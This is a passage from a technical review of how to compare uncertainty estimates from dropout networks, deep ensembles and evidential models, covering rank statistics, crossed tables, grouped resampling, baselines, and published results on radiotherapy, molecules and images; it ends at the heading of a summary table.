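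Heavier-tailed errors around each prediction lower the Spearman coefficient that correct uncertainties can reach, because chance then has more influence on each error. Since $\ln|E|=\ln u+\ln|\varepsilon|$, the size of the effect depends on how much the chance term, $\ln|\varepsilon|$, varies.

The standard deviation of $\ln|\varepsilon|$ is 1.11 for normal errors, 1.15 for Student-t errors with six degrees of freedom, and 1.21 for Student-t errors with three. Because these increases are modest, the expected coefficient fell only from 0.31 to 0.29 in the earlier example with six degrees of freedom.

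A heavy tail that comes from a mixture of easy and hard cases can have the opposite effect, because it widens the range of $u$. In the mixture with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a model that identifies the hard cases has an expected Spearman coefficient of 0.45 and an expected rejection ratio of 0.68. But if nothing in the inputs distinguishes the hard cases, the best a model can do is assign every case an uncertainty of 3.3, which leaves nothing to rank. The errors have the same distribution in both situations, so the expected coefficient can't be determined from a histogram of errors.

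*Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) reports a coefficient of 0.49 for a simulated data set with normally distributed errors and correct uncertainties that varied by a factor of five.

### Choosing by the cost of a missed error

The best way to treat large errors depends on how much harm a missed one does. A practical rule is to replace each absolute error with the harm from leaving it uncorrected, then compute the rejection ratio from those values. If harm is proportional to the error, this gives the ordinary rejection ratio. If harm levels off as errors grow, the errors need a cap, and if it grows faster than the error, squared errors may approximate it better. In the ten-case example, suppose harm equals the error in every case except the one with the largest error. Model A is then the better choice only if the harm from missing that largest error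 exceeds 11.

Spearman correlation is a reasonable choice when nobody can estimate the consequences of errors, or when most of the largest errors come from faulty reference values. It is a poor choice when a single missed error could be disastrous. In that case, it is better to count how many errors above the acceptable limit remain after the planned amount of review. Catching the error of 55 takes one review with model A but six with model B. Even a count of zero is weak evidence if the test set is small. If 1,000 accepted predictions contain no unacceptable errors, the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

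## Setting up a fair comparison

An ensemble may get a higher Spearman correlation than a dropout network because its uncertainty is better, because it had more computing time or more careful tuning, or because its errors are easier to rank. A fair comparison rules out all but the first of these explanations. Researchers should settle most of the choices below before they see any test results, because several options are usually defensible and a late choice can favour one method.

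### Same data, network, tuning and compute

All methods should be trained, tuned and tested on the same split of the data, and should share one network design except where a method requires its own parts. In *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?*, Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues (2021) did this for four methods that outline skin and lung lesions. They built every model on the same U-Net, a common segmentation network, and listed what they adjusted for each. For example, they chose the dropout rate by its results on separate validation images.

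Tuning is harder to equalise than architecture. In their work on radiotherapy doses, Tan and colleagues used the same base network for every model and trained each for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). But they also rewrote the evidential loss, tuned two of its weights and limited the network's outputs, partly because this made the uncertainty track the errors better. They describe no separate search for dropout or the ensemble, so some of the evidential model's good results could come from the extra work. A simple safeguard is to try the same number of settings for each method and pick the best by the same criterion on validation data.

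The methods can't use equal compute in every respect. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, rate dropout as needing little compute for training but a lot for prediction, and ensembles as needing a lot for both. Tan and colleagues trained one network for dropout and ran it 30 times per prediction, while their ensemble took five trainings and five runs per prediction. The evidential model needed one training and one run. A paper should state both numbers for every method. If it mentions only "an ensemble", readers can't tell how much compute the result took, and they can't reproduce it.

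An ensemble of five networks should be compared with a larger single network as well as with one of its own members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger network could replicate an ensemble's gains in accuracy, uncertainty and robustness.

### Same kind of uncertainty

Each comparison should use the same kind of uncertainty, total or epistemic, for every method. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used total uncertainty to decide which predictions to reject and epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. When a method defined no total uncertainty, they used another measure from its original paper. This kept the method in the benchmark, but its results were not strictly comparable with the others. In regression, the usual way to give dropout networks and ensembles a total uncertainty is to have each network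 output a noise variance too.

Scores with the same label can respond to different things. Tan and colleagues added random noise to their scans and measured how much the distribution of each score shifted. The ensemble's disagreement, nominally an epistemic score, shifted about as much as the evidential aleatoric uncertainty and about ten times as much as the dropout variance or the evidential epistemic uncertainty. It is therefore worth running both comparisons, total and epistemic, and naming the score used in each. A table column headed only "uncertainty" may mix total and epistemic scores.

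### Every score against every model's errors

Even with all of this fixed, each method makes its own predictions, so each score is tested against a different set of errors. The choice of method can also affect accuracy. Wollschläger, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecules* that dropout made predictions of molecular energies and forces less accurate, while ensembles predicted them well.

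The same uncertainty scores can give different results when the errors differ. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* (Yin, Panapitiya and colleagues, 2023) scored molecules by their distance to the training data, which doesn't depend on the model. For redox potential, a measure of how readily a molecule gains or loses electrons, the Spearman correlation between distance and error was 0.20 for one neural network, 0.16 for another and 0.12 for a model built from decision trees.

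High accuracy can also make a useless confidence score look good. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) describes two hypothetical classifiers. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.05 for the first and 0.23 for the second, so the first looks better even though its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

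A crossed table deals with this by testing every method's uncertainty scores against every method's errors. Suppose a dropout network and an ensemble predict the same six cases.

| Case | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout's error | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Ensemble's error | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Dropout's uncertainty rank | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ensemble's uncertainty rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

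The Spearman coefficients are as follows.

| Score | On dropout's errors | On the ensemble's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Ensemble | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Most papers report only the coefficient on each model's own errors. Here those are 0.77 for dropout and 0.60 for the ensemble, which makes dropout look better. The areas under the replacement curves, 2.75 for dropout and 1.46 for the ensemble, favour the ensemble, but mainly because its errors are half as large on average. Only comparisons within a column use the same errors, and the ensemble's score does better in both columns. Dropout had the higher coefficient on its own errors because those errors were easier to rank.

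Sometimes each score does best on its own model's errors, which means it contains information about that model's particular mistakes. The scores should then be compared in the column for the model whose predictions people will use. Crossed tables are suitable only for testing how well scores rank errors. A stated standard deviation describes one model's errors, so its calibration should be tested only on that model.

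Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, published a crossed table for language models. They paired one model's answers with another's confidence, then averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident were removed. For GPT-4's answers, random confidence would score 73.5%, its plain accuracy. GPT-4's own stated confidence scored 80.5%, while the probabilities that Llama 2, a weaker model, gave to its own answers scored 82.1%. One reason was that GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions, and another was that questions hard for one model tend to be hard for others. A confidence score can therefore do well by identifying hard questions, even if it contains nothing specific to the model it is supposed to describe.

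### Changing the score while the predictions stay fixed

In *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods*, Cattelan and Silva kept the predictions fixed and changed only the uncertainty score. They trained two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes. They built each kind as an ordinary network, an ensemble of four networks and a dropout model with ten passes. Within each model, they compared the available scores by the error rate at every level of coverage.

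The simplest score was the softmax response, the highest class probability in the model's final prediction. For ensembles and dropout, the alternatives included entropy, mutual information (a measure of disagreement) and two kinds of variance across the networks or passes. The softmax response was best or close to best over much of the curve. On CIFAR-10, the ensembles' disagreement scores performed similarly to one another, and on CIFAR-100 the softmax response worked best for the ensembles.

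Cattelan and Silva conclude that ensembles do well at selective classification partly because their predictions are better. The softmax response still benefits from the ensemble because it comes from the averaged probabilities. The dropout model had nearly the same accuracy on the full test set as the ordinary network but was better at removing wrong predictions, especially with one of the two network designs. This improvement in ranking didn't require a measure of disagreement.

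The experiment covers two small-image data sets and excludes scores from separately trained networks. It also compares scores within each model, so it doesn't show how the ensemble's scores would rank dropout's errors. In regression, the closest equivalent of the softmax response is the noise variance that a single network predicts, which makes it a useful extra row in a crossed table.

### Choosing the unit of analysis

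A scan may contain a million voxels, but they aren't independent tests, because neighbouring voxels have similar errors and a whole patient may be easy or hard. The researcher therefore has to decide whether the uncertainty should identify difficult patients or difficult regions within a patient.

Suppose we have an easy patient and a hard patient, with four voxels each.

| | Easy patient | Hard patient |
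|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty scores | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Absolute errors | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 5, 7 |

The Spearman coefficient is 0 within each patient. Pooling the eight voxels raises it to 0.76, entirely because the hard patient has both higher scores and larger errors. The scores would help someone choose which patient's plan to check, but not where in the plan to look.

Pooling can also hide a relation. *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations* (Bland and Altman, 1995) analysed 47 pairs of measurements of acidity and carbon dioxide from eight people. The pooled correlation was −0.07, but the correlation within people was −0.51. The second part (1995) reports a correlation of 0.09 between the eight people's averages. It notes that this correlation is based on eight observations, not 47, even if the software prints a different number.

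We can measure the correlation within people by subtracting each person's average from both variables and correlating what remains. This is equivalent to fitting parallel lines, one per person. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes the method in detail and gives an invented example in which the correlation is 0.96 within people but 0.13 between their averages. Czolbe and colleagues used this method and found a significant correlation between uncertainty and segmentation error for every model on both of their data sets. For a rank statistic, we can instead simply calculate Spearman's coefficient separately for each patient and average the results.

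The choice affected which method scored higher in Tan and colleagues' results. Over all voxels, the coefficient was 0.69 for evidential epistemic uncertainty and 0.66 for the ensemble. For patient averages, the ensemble scored higher, with 0.86 against 0.83. With 100 test patients, coefficients of this size have a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the ensemble's lead could be due to chance. The evidential coefficient also varied by body region, from 0.48 in the larynx to 0.84 in the parotid glands. If a paper reports one coefficient for grouped data without saying how it treated the groups, readers can't tell what the coefficient measures.

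### Resampling whole groups and training again

The bootstrap should follow the same grouping. Each repetition draws patients with replacement, keeps all the voxels of each patient drawn, and computes the difference in the statistic between the two methods being compared. The middle 95% of the differences from a few thousand repetitions gives an interval. If the statistic is an average of per-patient coefficients, resampling those coefficients is enough and takes seconds.

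Both methods must use the same patients in each repetition, because a patient who is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' results across cases. If each method has a standard error of 0.03 and $r$ is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.019, compared with 0.042 for two separate sets of patients. A difference of 0.05 would be convincing in the paired comparison but not in the unpaired one. (Miller's own example says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but by the paper's formula it is a half.)

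Ignoring the groups makes results look too precise. For averages over equal groups of $m$ cases, Miller's formula for grouped data multiplies the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 10,000 voxels per patient, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard error about ten times as large.

The effect was smaller in published tests of language models, where groups have far fewer items each. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares models' research proposals, resampled 200 groups of six comparisons instead of single comparisons. The intervals became 11% to 27% wider, but the order of the models stayed the same.

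*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that the number of cases varies between bootstrap samples when groups differ in size, and advises looking at the distribution of the bootstrap results as well as the interval. A few huge groups can make that distribution very uneven. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups. Three methods give three pairs to compare, which makes a chance difference more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) starts with a single test of whether any of the models differ. For two models, this test gives the same answer as the paired comparison.

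Resampling patients doesn't show how the results would change if the networks were retrained. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) notes this limit of its own standard errors, which come from ten resampled splits of the data and apply only to the models already trained. Retraining matters especially for evidential epistemic uncertainty, which can depend on the random initialisation. Each method therefore needs several training runs with different random seeds. Five runs of a five-member ensemble require 25 networks, because reusing members would understate the variation between runs. With so few runs, it is better to report the difference between methods for each run than to rely on a standard error. A paper that gives an interval for each method but none for the difference, or results from only one seed, has probably skipped this step.

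### Baselines

A constant uncertainty can't rank predictions, so its Spearman coefficient is undefined and its expected rejection ratio is 0. It is still a useful baseline for calibration, because setting it to the typical error on the validation data may give good overall coverage. A more elaborate method should at least match that coverage.

Shuffling the scores gives the result to expect by chance, but with grouped data that result depends on whether the scores are shuffled across all groups or only within each one. In the two-patient example, shuffling all eight scores gives an average coefficient of 0. Shuffling only within each patient gives an average of 0.76, the same as with the original scores, so the pooled result came entirely from the difference between patients.

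Distance to the training data takes little compute to calculate and needs no special training. Yin and colleagues averaged the distances from each test molecule to its three nearest training molecules. The table shows the Spearman coefficients for their solubility predictions.

| Score | Graph network | Network using molecular descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to training data | 0.143 | 0.151 |
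| Dropout | 0.109 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble | −0.010 | 0.296 |
| Evidential | 0.145 | 0.381 |

On the graph network, which reads a molecule as atoms and bonds, the distance did better than dropout and the ensemble, and about as well as the evidential score. On the other network, it did worse than all three. Without the distance baseline, a reader might have attributed the evidential model's 0.145 to something only an evidential model could provide.

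In segmentation, errors tend to lie near the edge of the predicted shape, so the edge itself is a strong baseline, as it was in the CRISP experiments. Much of the uncertainty in Czolbe and colleagues' example images also lay near the edge. The entropy of an ordinary U-Net is another baseline worth including, because the same study found that it indicated pixel-level errors about as well as the more complex methods. For regression, researchers can try the size of the prediction, since large values often have large errors.

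### What to report

A report needs a rank statistic, such as Spearman correlation, and one that accounts for the size of errors, such as the rejection ratio. With each, it needs to give the value that correct uncertainties would reach. The report also needs a calibration check, because good ranking doesn't imply good calibration. On redox potential, Yin and colleagues' evidential model and a network that directly predicts its own variance had almost the same Spearman coefficients, 0.386 and 0.384. Yin and colleagues also grouped the predictions by uncertainty and compared the predicted and actual errors in each group. The gap averaged 7.4 times the predicted error for the evidential model and 0.27 times for the other network.

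Lightning UQ Box's *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty* measures calibration by comparing the share of true values that should fall below each of many predicted quantiles with the share that does, then averaging the gaps. Opposite calibration errors can cancel out over a whole test set, so the check should also be run separately on the least and most uncertain predictions.

### An example report

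The following report uses two invented models, and all the figures are made up.

**Task and data.** Both models predict the radiation dose in every voxel. The data include 240 patients for training, 40 for validation and 80 for testing.

Both methods use the same network and 20 tuning trials, with settings chosen by likelihood on the validation patients. The results below are averages over five training seeds per method.

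The uncertainty score is the total standard deviation in grays. Each ranking statistic is the average of its per-patient values. The reference values in brackets are calculated assuming normally distributed errors.

| | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained per seed | 1 | 5 |
| Network runs per prediction | 30 | 5 |
| Mean absolute error (grays) | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Spearman correlation, own errors | 0.38 (0.47) | 0.36 (0.45) |
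| Rejection ratio, own errors | 0.42 (0.53) | 0.41 (0.51) |
| Errors within 1.96 stated standard deviations | 84% | 93% |
| Same, least uncertain fifth of voxels | 71% | 92% |
| Same, most uncertain fifth of voxels | 90% | 94% |

The crossed table gives the Spearman correlation followed by the rejection ratio.

| Score | On dropout's errors | On the ensemble's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.31, 0.35 |
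| Ensemble | 0.41, 0.46 | 0.36, 0.41 |
| Closeness to the edge of the target region | 0.22, 0.25 | 0.19, 0.22 |
| Distance to similar training voxels | 0.12, 0.14 | 0.10, 0.12 |
| Shuffled within patients | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Constant | undefined, 0.00 | undefined, 0.00 |

The ensemble's Spearman correlation is higher than dropout's by 0.03 on dropout's errors (95% interval 0.01 to 0.05) and by 0.05 on the ensemble's errors (0.02 to 0.08). Its rejection ratio is higher by 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) and 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10), respectively. The intervals come from 2,000 paired resamples of patients, and all four differences favour the ensemble in every seed.

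The ensemble predicts doses more accurately, and its uncertainties rank both models' errors slightly better. Dropout has the higher coefficient on its own errors only because those errors are easier to rank. Ranking errors by closeness to the edge alone gives more than half of either model's Spearman correlation. Dropout's smallest uncertainties are much too small, so its intervals need correcting before anyone relies on them. The ensemble took five times as many training runs, and the comparison didn't include a larger single network trained with the same compute.

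## What comparisons of the three methods have found

Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions, and fewer still test Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and an evidential model on the same data. Tan and colleagues did so for radiotherapy doses, using both Spearman correlation and mutual information. Their results mostly favour the evidential model, but the margins are small and the methods rank differently on other data.

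### Predicting radiation doses

Before radiotherapy, clinicians plan how much radiation each part of the body should receive. Tan and colleagues trained networks to predict this dose in every voxel from a patient's scan and the outlines of the targets and nearby organs. The data came from OpenKBP, a public competition, and covered 340 patients with head and neck cancer: 200 for training, 40 for validation and 100 for testing.

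The models shared a 3D U-Net design with about six million weights. Dropout used 30 passes, the ensemble used five networks, and the evidential model used a single pass and was trained with an altered loss. The dropout and ensemble uncertainty scores were the variances of the predictions, while the evidential model gave separate epistemic and aleatoric scores.

| | Evidential, epistemic | Evidential, aleatoric | Dropout | Ensemble |
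|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (grays) | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.10 |
| Mean variance (squared grays) | 2.80 | 0.20 | 2.12 | 3.42 |
| Spearman, all voxels | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Spearman, patient averages | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Mutual information with the error | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The evidential epistemic score comes first on two of the three measures of association, and the ensemble comes first on patient averages. The epistemic variance is on average 14 times the aleatoric variance, which fits Meinert and colleagues' argument that the regulariser pushes uncertainty into the epistemic part. The total variance, which the table omits, would therefore probably rank the voxels much as the epistemic variance does.

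The median-error curves described earlier rose with the uncertainty threshold for all three methods. The evidential curve was closest to a straight line, which Tan and colleagues interpret as more uniform sensitivity to errors.

Nguyen and colleagues had already compared dropout with an ensemble on the same data in 2021, training each network in the ensemble on only part of the training set. According to Tan and colleagues, the ensemble in that study was more accurate and its uncertainty correlated better with the errors. Ensembles have therefore outperformed dropout twice on these data, at least by correlation.

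### Checking the radiotherapy results

Some of the gaps in the table are too small to interpret. The ensemble's lead over the evidential model on patient averages could be due to chance. If we treat the methods' results as independent, the evidential model's lead over dropout is about one and a half standard errors of the difference, and the ensemble's lead over dropout is about two. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, but it needs the results for each patient. The voxel-level gaps of 0.03 to 0.07 are also hard to judge, because Tan and colleagues report no intervals and no repeated training runs.

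Mutual information and Spearman correlation also rank dropout and the ensemble differently. The ensemble has the higher Spearman coefficient (0.66 against 0.62), but dropout has the higher mutual information (0.60 against 0.56). If uncertainty and error had a joint normal distribution after rescaling, the evidential model's Spearman coefficient of 0.69 would imply mutual information of about 0.35 nats, or 0.50 bits. The ensemble's coefficient would imply 0.44 bits and dropout's 0.38. The reported mutual information is higher than the implied value for all three models, whether the reported values are in bits or nats.

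The test set has so many voxels that the usual histogram bias is unlikely to explain the excess. The relation may not have a normal shape, or the grouping of the scores may have affected the estimates. Tan and colleagues state neither the estimator nor the unit, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The difference of 0.04 between dropout and the ensemble could simply result from applying the same groups to two sets of scores with different spreads.

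The evidential model also had the benefit of the extra tuning described in the previous section. Tan and colleagues did this tuning on the validation patients, so it doesn't invalidate the test results. But the dropout model kept the shared base network's dropout rates, which ranged from 10% to 30% depending on the layer, and other rates might have given a better ranking.

The straighter threshold curve is not evidence of a better ranking, because squaring the scores or taking their square roots changes the curve's shape but not the order of the predictions. The scores here are variances. If they are well calibrated, a prediction with four times the variance has only twice the typical error, so the curve would usually flatten as the threshold rises.

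Tan and colleagues also give results for ten regions of the body, but only for the evidential model. The targets are regions that should receive 56, 63 or 70 grays.

| Region | Mean error (grays) | Mean epistemic variance | Mean aleatoric variance | Spearman, epistemic | Spearman, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 70 grays | 2.23 | 2.63 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Target, 63 grays | 2.16 | 2.65 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
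| Target, 56 grays | 1.87 | 2.36 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Brainstem | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Spinal cord | 1.59 | 2.49 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Right parotid gland | 1.38 | 2.43 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Left parotid gland | 1.45 | 2.78 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Oesophagus | 0.98 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Larynx | 2.46 | 1.95 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Mandible | 4.02 | 3.77 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

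Within regions, the epistemic score has the higher coefficient in seven, ties in two and has the lower one in the mandible, where the errors are largest. Across regions, Tan and colleagues report a Spearman coefficient of 0.80 between mean error and mean epistemic variance, and 0.57 for the aleatoric variance.

Those two numbers are the Pearson correlations of the values in the table. The Spearman coefficients are 0.56 for the epistemic variance and 0.68 for the aleatoric variance, so the order reverses. Much of the difference comes from the mandible, which has by far the largest mean error and the largest epistemic variance. Without it, both Pearson correlations are about 0.65. Ten regions are too few to decide between the two scores, and the published figures don't show whether the coefficients in the main table are also mislabeled.

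The uncertainties from all three methods were too small. If the errors were normal and the stated variances correct, the mean absolute error would be at most 0.8 times the square root of the mean variance. It was 1.8 times that square root for the evidential model's total variance, 2.3 times for dropout and 1.7 times for the ensemble. The standard deviations would need to be more than twice as large to match the errors, although Tan and colleagues considered their overall scale reasonable. The shortfall is less surprising for dropout and the ensemble, whose scores leave out noise.

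The high coefficients are also partly due to the task. If the logarithms of the uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the middle 95% of the uncertainties must span a factor of roughly 70 for correct uncertainties to reach a Spearman coefficient of 0.69. That range is plausible in a body where some voxels receive almost no dose and others receive 70 grays, but few sets of molecules have uncertainties that vary that much. A dropout coefficient of 0.62 here is therefore not necessarily a better result than one of 0.2 on molecules.

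### Molecules, materials and proteins

Early tests on molecules included dropout and ensembles but not evidential regression, which was still new. *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* found that ensembles consistently outperformed dropout, even though the dropout networks learned their dropout rates during training. This held whether each ensemble member was trained on all the data or on a different sample of it.

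In 2020, Hirschfeld and colleagues reported a broader test in *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*. They used five sets of molecules, with eight random splits of each and one split that put unusual molecular skeletons in the test set. They tested ensembles of 16 networks and dropout rates of 10% and 20%. They applied the methods to graph networks and to networks that read a fixed list of molecular features.

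No method ranked errors well on every data set. A graph network that predicted its own variance had a Spearman coefficient of about 0.65 on a property that a simple formula calculates from the molecule's structure, but about 0.1 on measured lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The most confident quarter of its predictions had a root-mean-square error 75% lower than that of the whole test set on the calculated property, but larger errors than the whole test set on lipophilicity. The lipophilicity measurements were noisy and covered a narrow range, so Hirschfeld and colleagues did not expect any method to do well on them.

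Across all five data sets, that graph network and a random forest trained on a graph network's internal features gave the best rankings. The ordinary ensemble of graph networks did nearly as well. Hirschfeld and colleagues warn that testing on only one data set could lead to completely wrong conclusions about which method is better.

Yin and colleagues tested all three methods on solubility and redox potential. With the descriptor network, which reads precomputed molecular features, the evidential model clearly led on solubility (see the earlier table). The order was the same for redox potential, where the evidential model scored 0.39, the ensemble 0.27 and dropout 0.25. With the graph network, however, dropout led with 0.11, followed by the ensemble with 0.03 and the evidential model with 0.01.

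Which methods did well depended more on the network than on the property. Yin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the methods' Spearman coefficients on the two properties, so methods that did well on one usually did well on the other. Between the two kinds of network, the correlation was −0.66, so methods that ranked errors well with one network tended to do poorly with the other.

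Their results also suggest that the evidential model's lead with the descriptor network may have come from learning how large errors usually are for each kind of molecule, which doesn't require an evidential distribution. A network that predicted only a mean and a variance almost matched it on solubility, with 0.378 against 0.381, as it did on redox potential. The dropout and ensemble scores contained only the variance between predictions.

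Evidential regression did less well in a 2023 study of the forces between atoms by another group, Tan, Urata and colleagues. They compared ensembles with several single-network methods on three data sets. No method was consistently best, but evidential regression was never the preferable choice. Ensembles were better on unfamiliar configurations and made simulations more stable. In a protein engineering benchmark, Greenman and colleagues also found that no method was best across all data sets, splits and measures.

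Ensembles had a clearer lead in *MUBen* (2023), where they consistently performed best overall. The paper tested uncertainty methods on several kinds of pretrained molecular model, measuring both accuracy and uncertainty on molecules whose skeletons differed from those in training. In regression, though, two Bayesian methods that sample a network's weights estimated uncertainty exceptionally well without consistently improving the predictions. A method's overall rank can therefore understate how well it estimates uncertainty.

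How an ensemble is trained can also change which of its scores works best. In Tolloso and colleagues' experiments on molecular energies, pretraining improved the AUSE of epistemic, aleatoric and total uncertainty on all four test sets, averaged over five splits of the data. The epistemic score was the weakest of the three on every test set without pretraining, but matched or beat the aleatoric score on three of the four with it. Comparing methods only by the epistemic score, which measures disagreement between ensemble members, could therefore undervalue ensembles trained from scratch.

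### Images and genomics

In classification, an evidential network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 methods, including two such networks, dropout and ensembles. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they started 18 of the methods from the same pretrained network and ran each with five random seeds.

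Mucsányi and colleagues first used AUROC to test whether wrong predictions had higher uncertainty than correct ones. Most methods, including dropout and the ensemble, scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network. The two evidential networks scored considerably better, but they also classified fewer images correctly. When the researchers required similar accuracy, the evidential networks lost their advantage. These networks also did worse than most methods on the area under the accuracy curve, which is higher for models that make fewer mistakes overall.

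As in regression, a less accurate model can make errors that are easier to flag. Suppose two models make the same 20 subtle mistakes, but the second also gets 20 obviously blurred photographs wrong. The second model may well have a higher AUROC, because blurred photographs are easy to recognise as uncertain. Someone choosing between them would still prefer the model that makes only 20 mistakes.

Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 formulas for turning a method's outputs into one score and used the best for each task. This keeps a poor choice of formula from counting against a method, but it also gives some methods more chances to do well by luck. They repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. The methods' rankings on the two collections had a correlation of 0.5 or lower on nine of the 13 tasks.

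The ensemble had a larger lead in *RADMI* (2026), which compares uncertainty maps with maps of wrongly labelled pixels. The ensemble's Spearman coefficient was 0.57, against 0.38 for dropout with 20 passes. The RADMI method approximates the ensemble's uncertainty with less computation, and the paper uses the ensemble's higher coefficient to justify treating it as the standard to match.

These coefficients need a different scale from those for numerical errors. If a share $p$ of the pixels is wrong and no uncertainty scores tie, even a perfect separation of right and wrong pixels gives a Spearman coefficient of only

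$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

The maximum Spearman coefficient is 0.52 when 10% of the pixels are wrong and 0.69 when 20% are, so a coefficient of 0.5 could be close to perfect on one image and mediocre on another.

Saran and colleagues trained genomics models to similar accuracy, then tested whether their uncertainty responded sensibly to problems such as wrong labels, rare classes and unfamiliar data. Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution for each weight, responded most consistently. Dropout matched them on DNA and RNA sequences, but on single-cell data it was uncertain about every cell. The ensembles' responses were less specific to the problem. These tests do not measure how well uncertainty ranks errors, but dropout again worked on one kind of data and failed on another.

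### Other scores that beat dropout or ensembles

Several recent studies compare dropout or an ensemble with a method other than these three. In *POINT²*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted ten properties of polymers, including density, melting temperature and gas permeability. They compared dropout networks with quantile random forests, which use many decision trees to estimate the spread of the labels. Each method used five descriptions of the polymers' structure.

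Averaged over the descriptions, the Spearman coefficients ranged from 0.23 to 0.42 for the forests and from 0.08 to 0.27 for dropout. The forests had the higher average on all ten properties and the higher coefficient in 47 of the 50 separate comparisons. Some of these comparisons are uncertain because the smallest test set had only 102 polymers, but chance can't explain such a consistent result. The dropout networks had the lower average error on nine properties and tied on the other, so the forests' higher coefficients were not due to better accuracy.

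Xu and colleagues attribute the forests' success to estimating the distribution of the labels, which dropout does not do. The forests' uncertainty score therefore includes noise that the dropout score mostly leaves out. A useful further test would be to compare the forests with a dropout network that also predicts a noise variance.

Particle image velocimetry measures how a fluid moves by tracking particles between two images. In *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared an ensemble of four networks with a separate network trained to predict the main model's errors. They also tried rotating the images and measuring how much the predictions changed.

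| Spearman coefficient | Error-predicting network | Ensemble | Rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images like the training data | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Same images with strong noise | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Unseen scene, alley | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unseen scene, bamboo | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Unseen rotating flow | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The error-predicting network was by far the best on familiar images, but the ensemble beat it on the noisy images and on two of the three unseen scenes. The network's intervals failed more severely, containing only 5% to 26% of the errors on the unseen scenes when they should have contained about 95%. A score that learns the typical size of errors from examples can fail when the inputs change, even if it beats an ensemble on an ordinary test set.

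Wang and colleagues also tested blurred images, but those results are hard to trust. The ensemble's coefficient is 0.82 with no blur but 0.49 in the noise experiment with no added noise, even though both figures supposedly cover the same unaltered test images.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression*, trained each layer of a network separately instead of sending errors back through the whole network. Each layer makes its own prediction, and the disagreement between layers is the uncertainty score. On four simulated tasks, the score's Spearman correlation with prediction error averaged 0.59, compared with 0.33 for dropout with ten passes and 0.30 for a snapshot ensemble, which combines five versions of one network from different stages of training.

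The new score came from a new model, while the two older scores, dropout and snapshots, came from a network trained in the usual way. On the two tasks where the new score did best, with coefficients of 0.74 and 0.83, the new model's errors were about twice as large as the ordinary network's. On another task the models were equally accurate, and the new score still led dropout by 0.50 to 0.25. On the remaining task the lead was only 0.29 to 0.27. Dropout beat the snapshots on all four tasks, but the snapshots came from a single run to save training time, so this result doesn't show that dropout would beat a full deep ensemble.

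### Which orderings recur

The table lists the Spearman coefficients from tests that include at least two of the three methods. For the radiation doses, the evidential model's coefficient uses its epistemic variance. Coefficients are comparable only within a row, because the errors vary more in some rows than in others.

| Test | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential |
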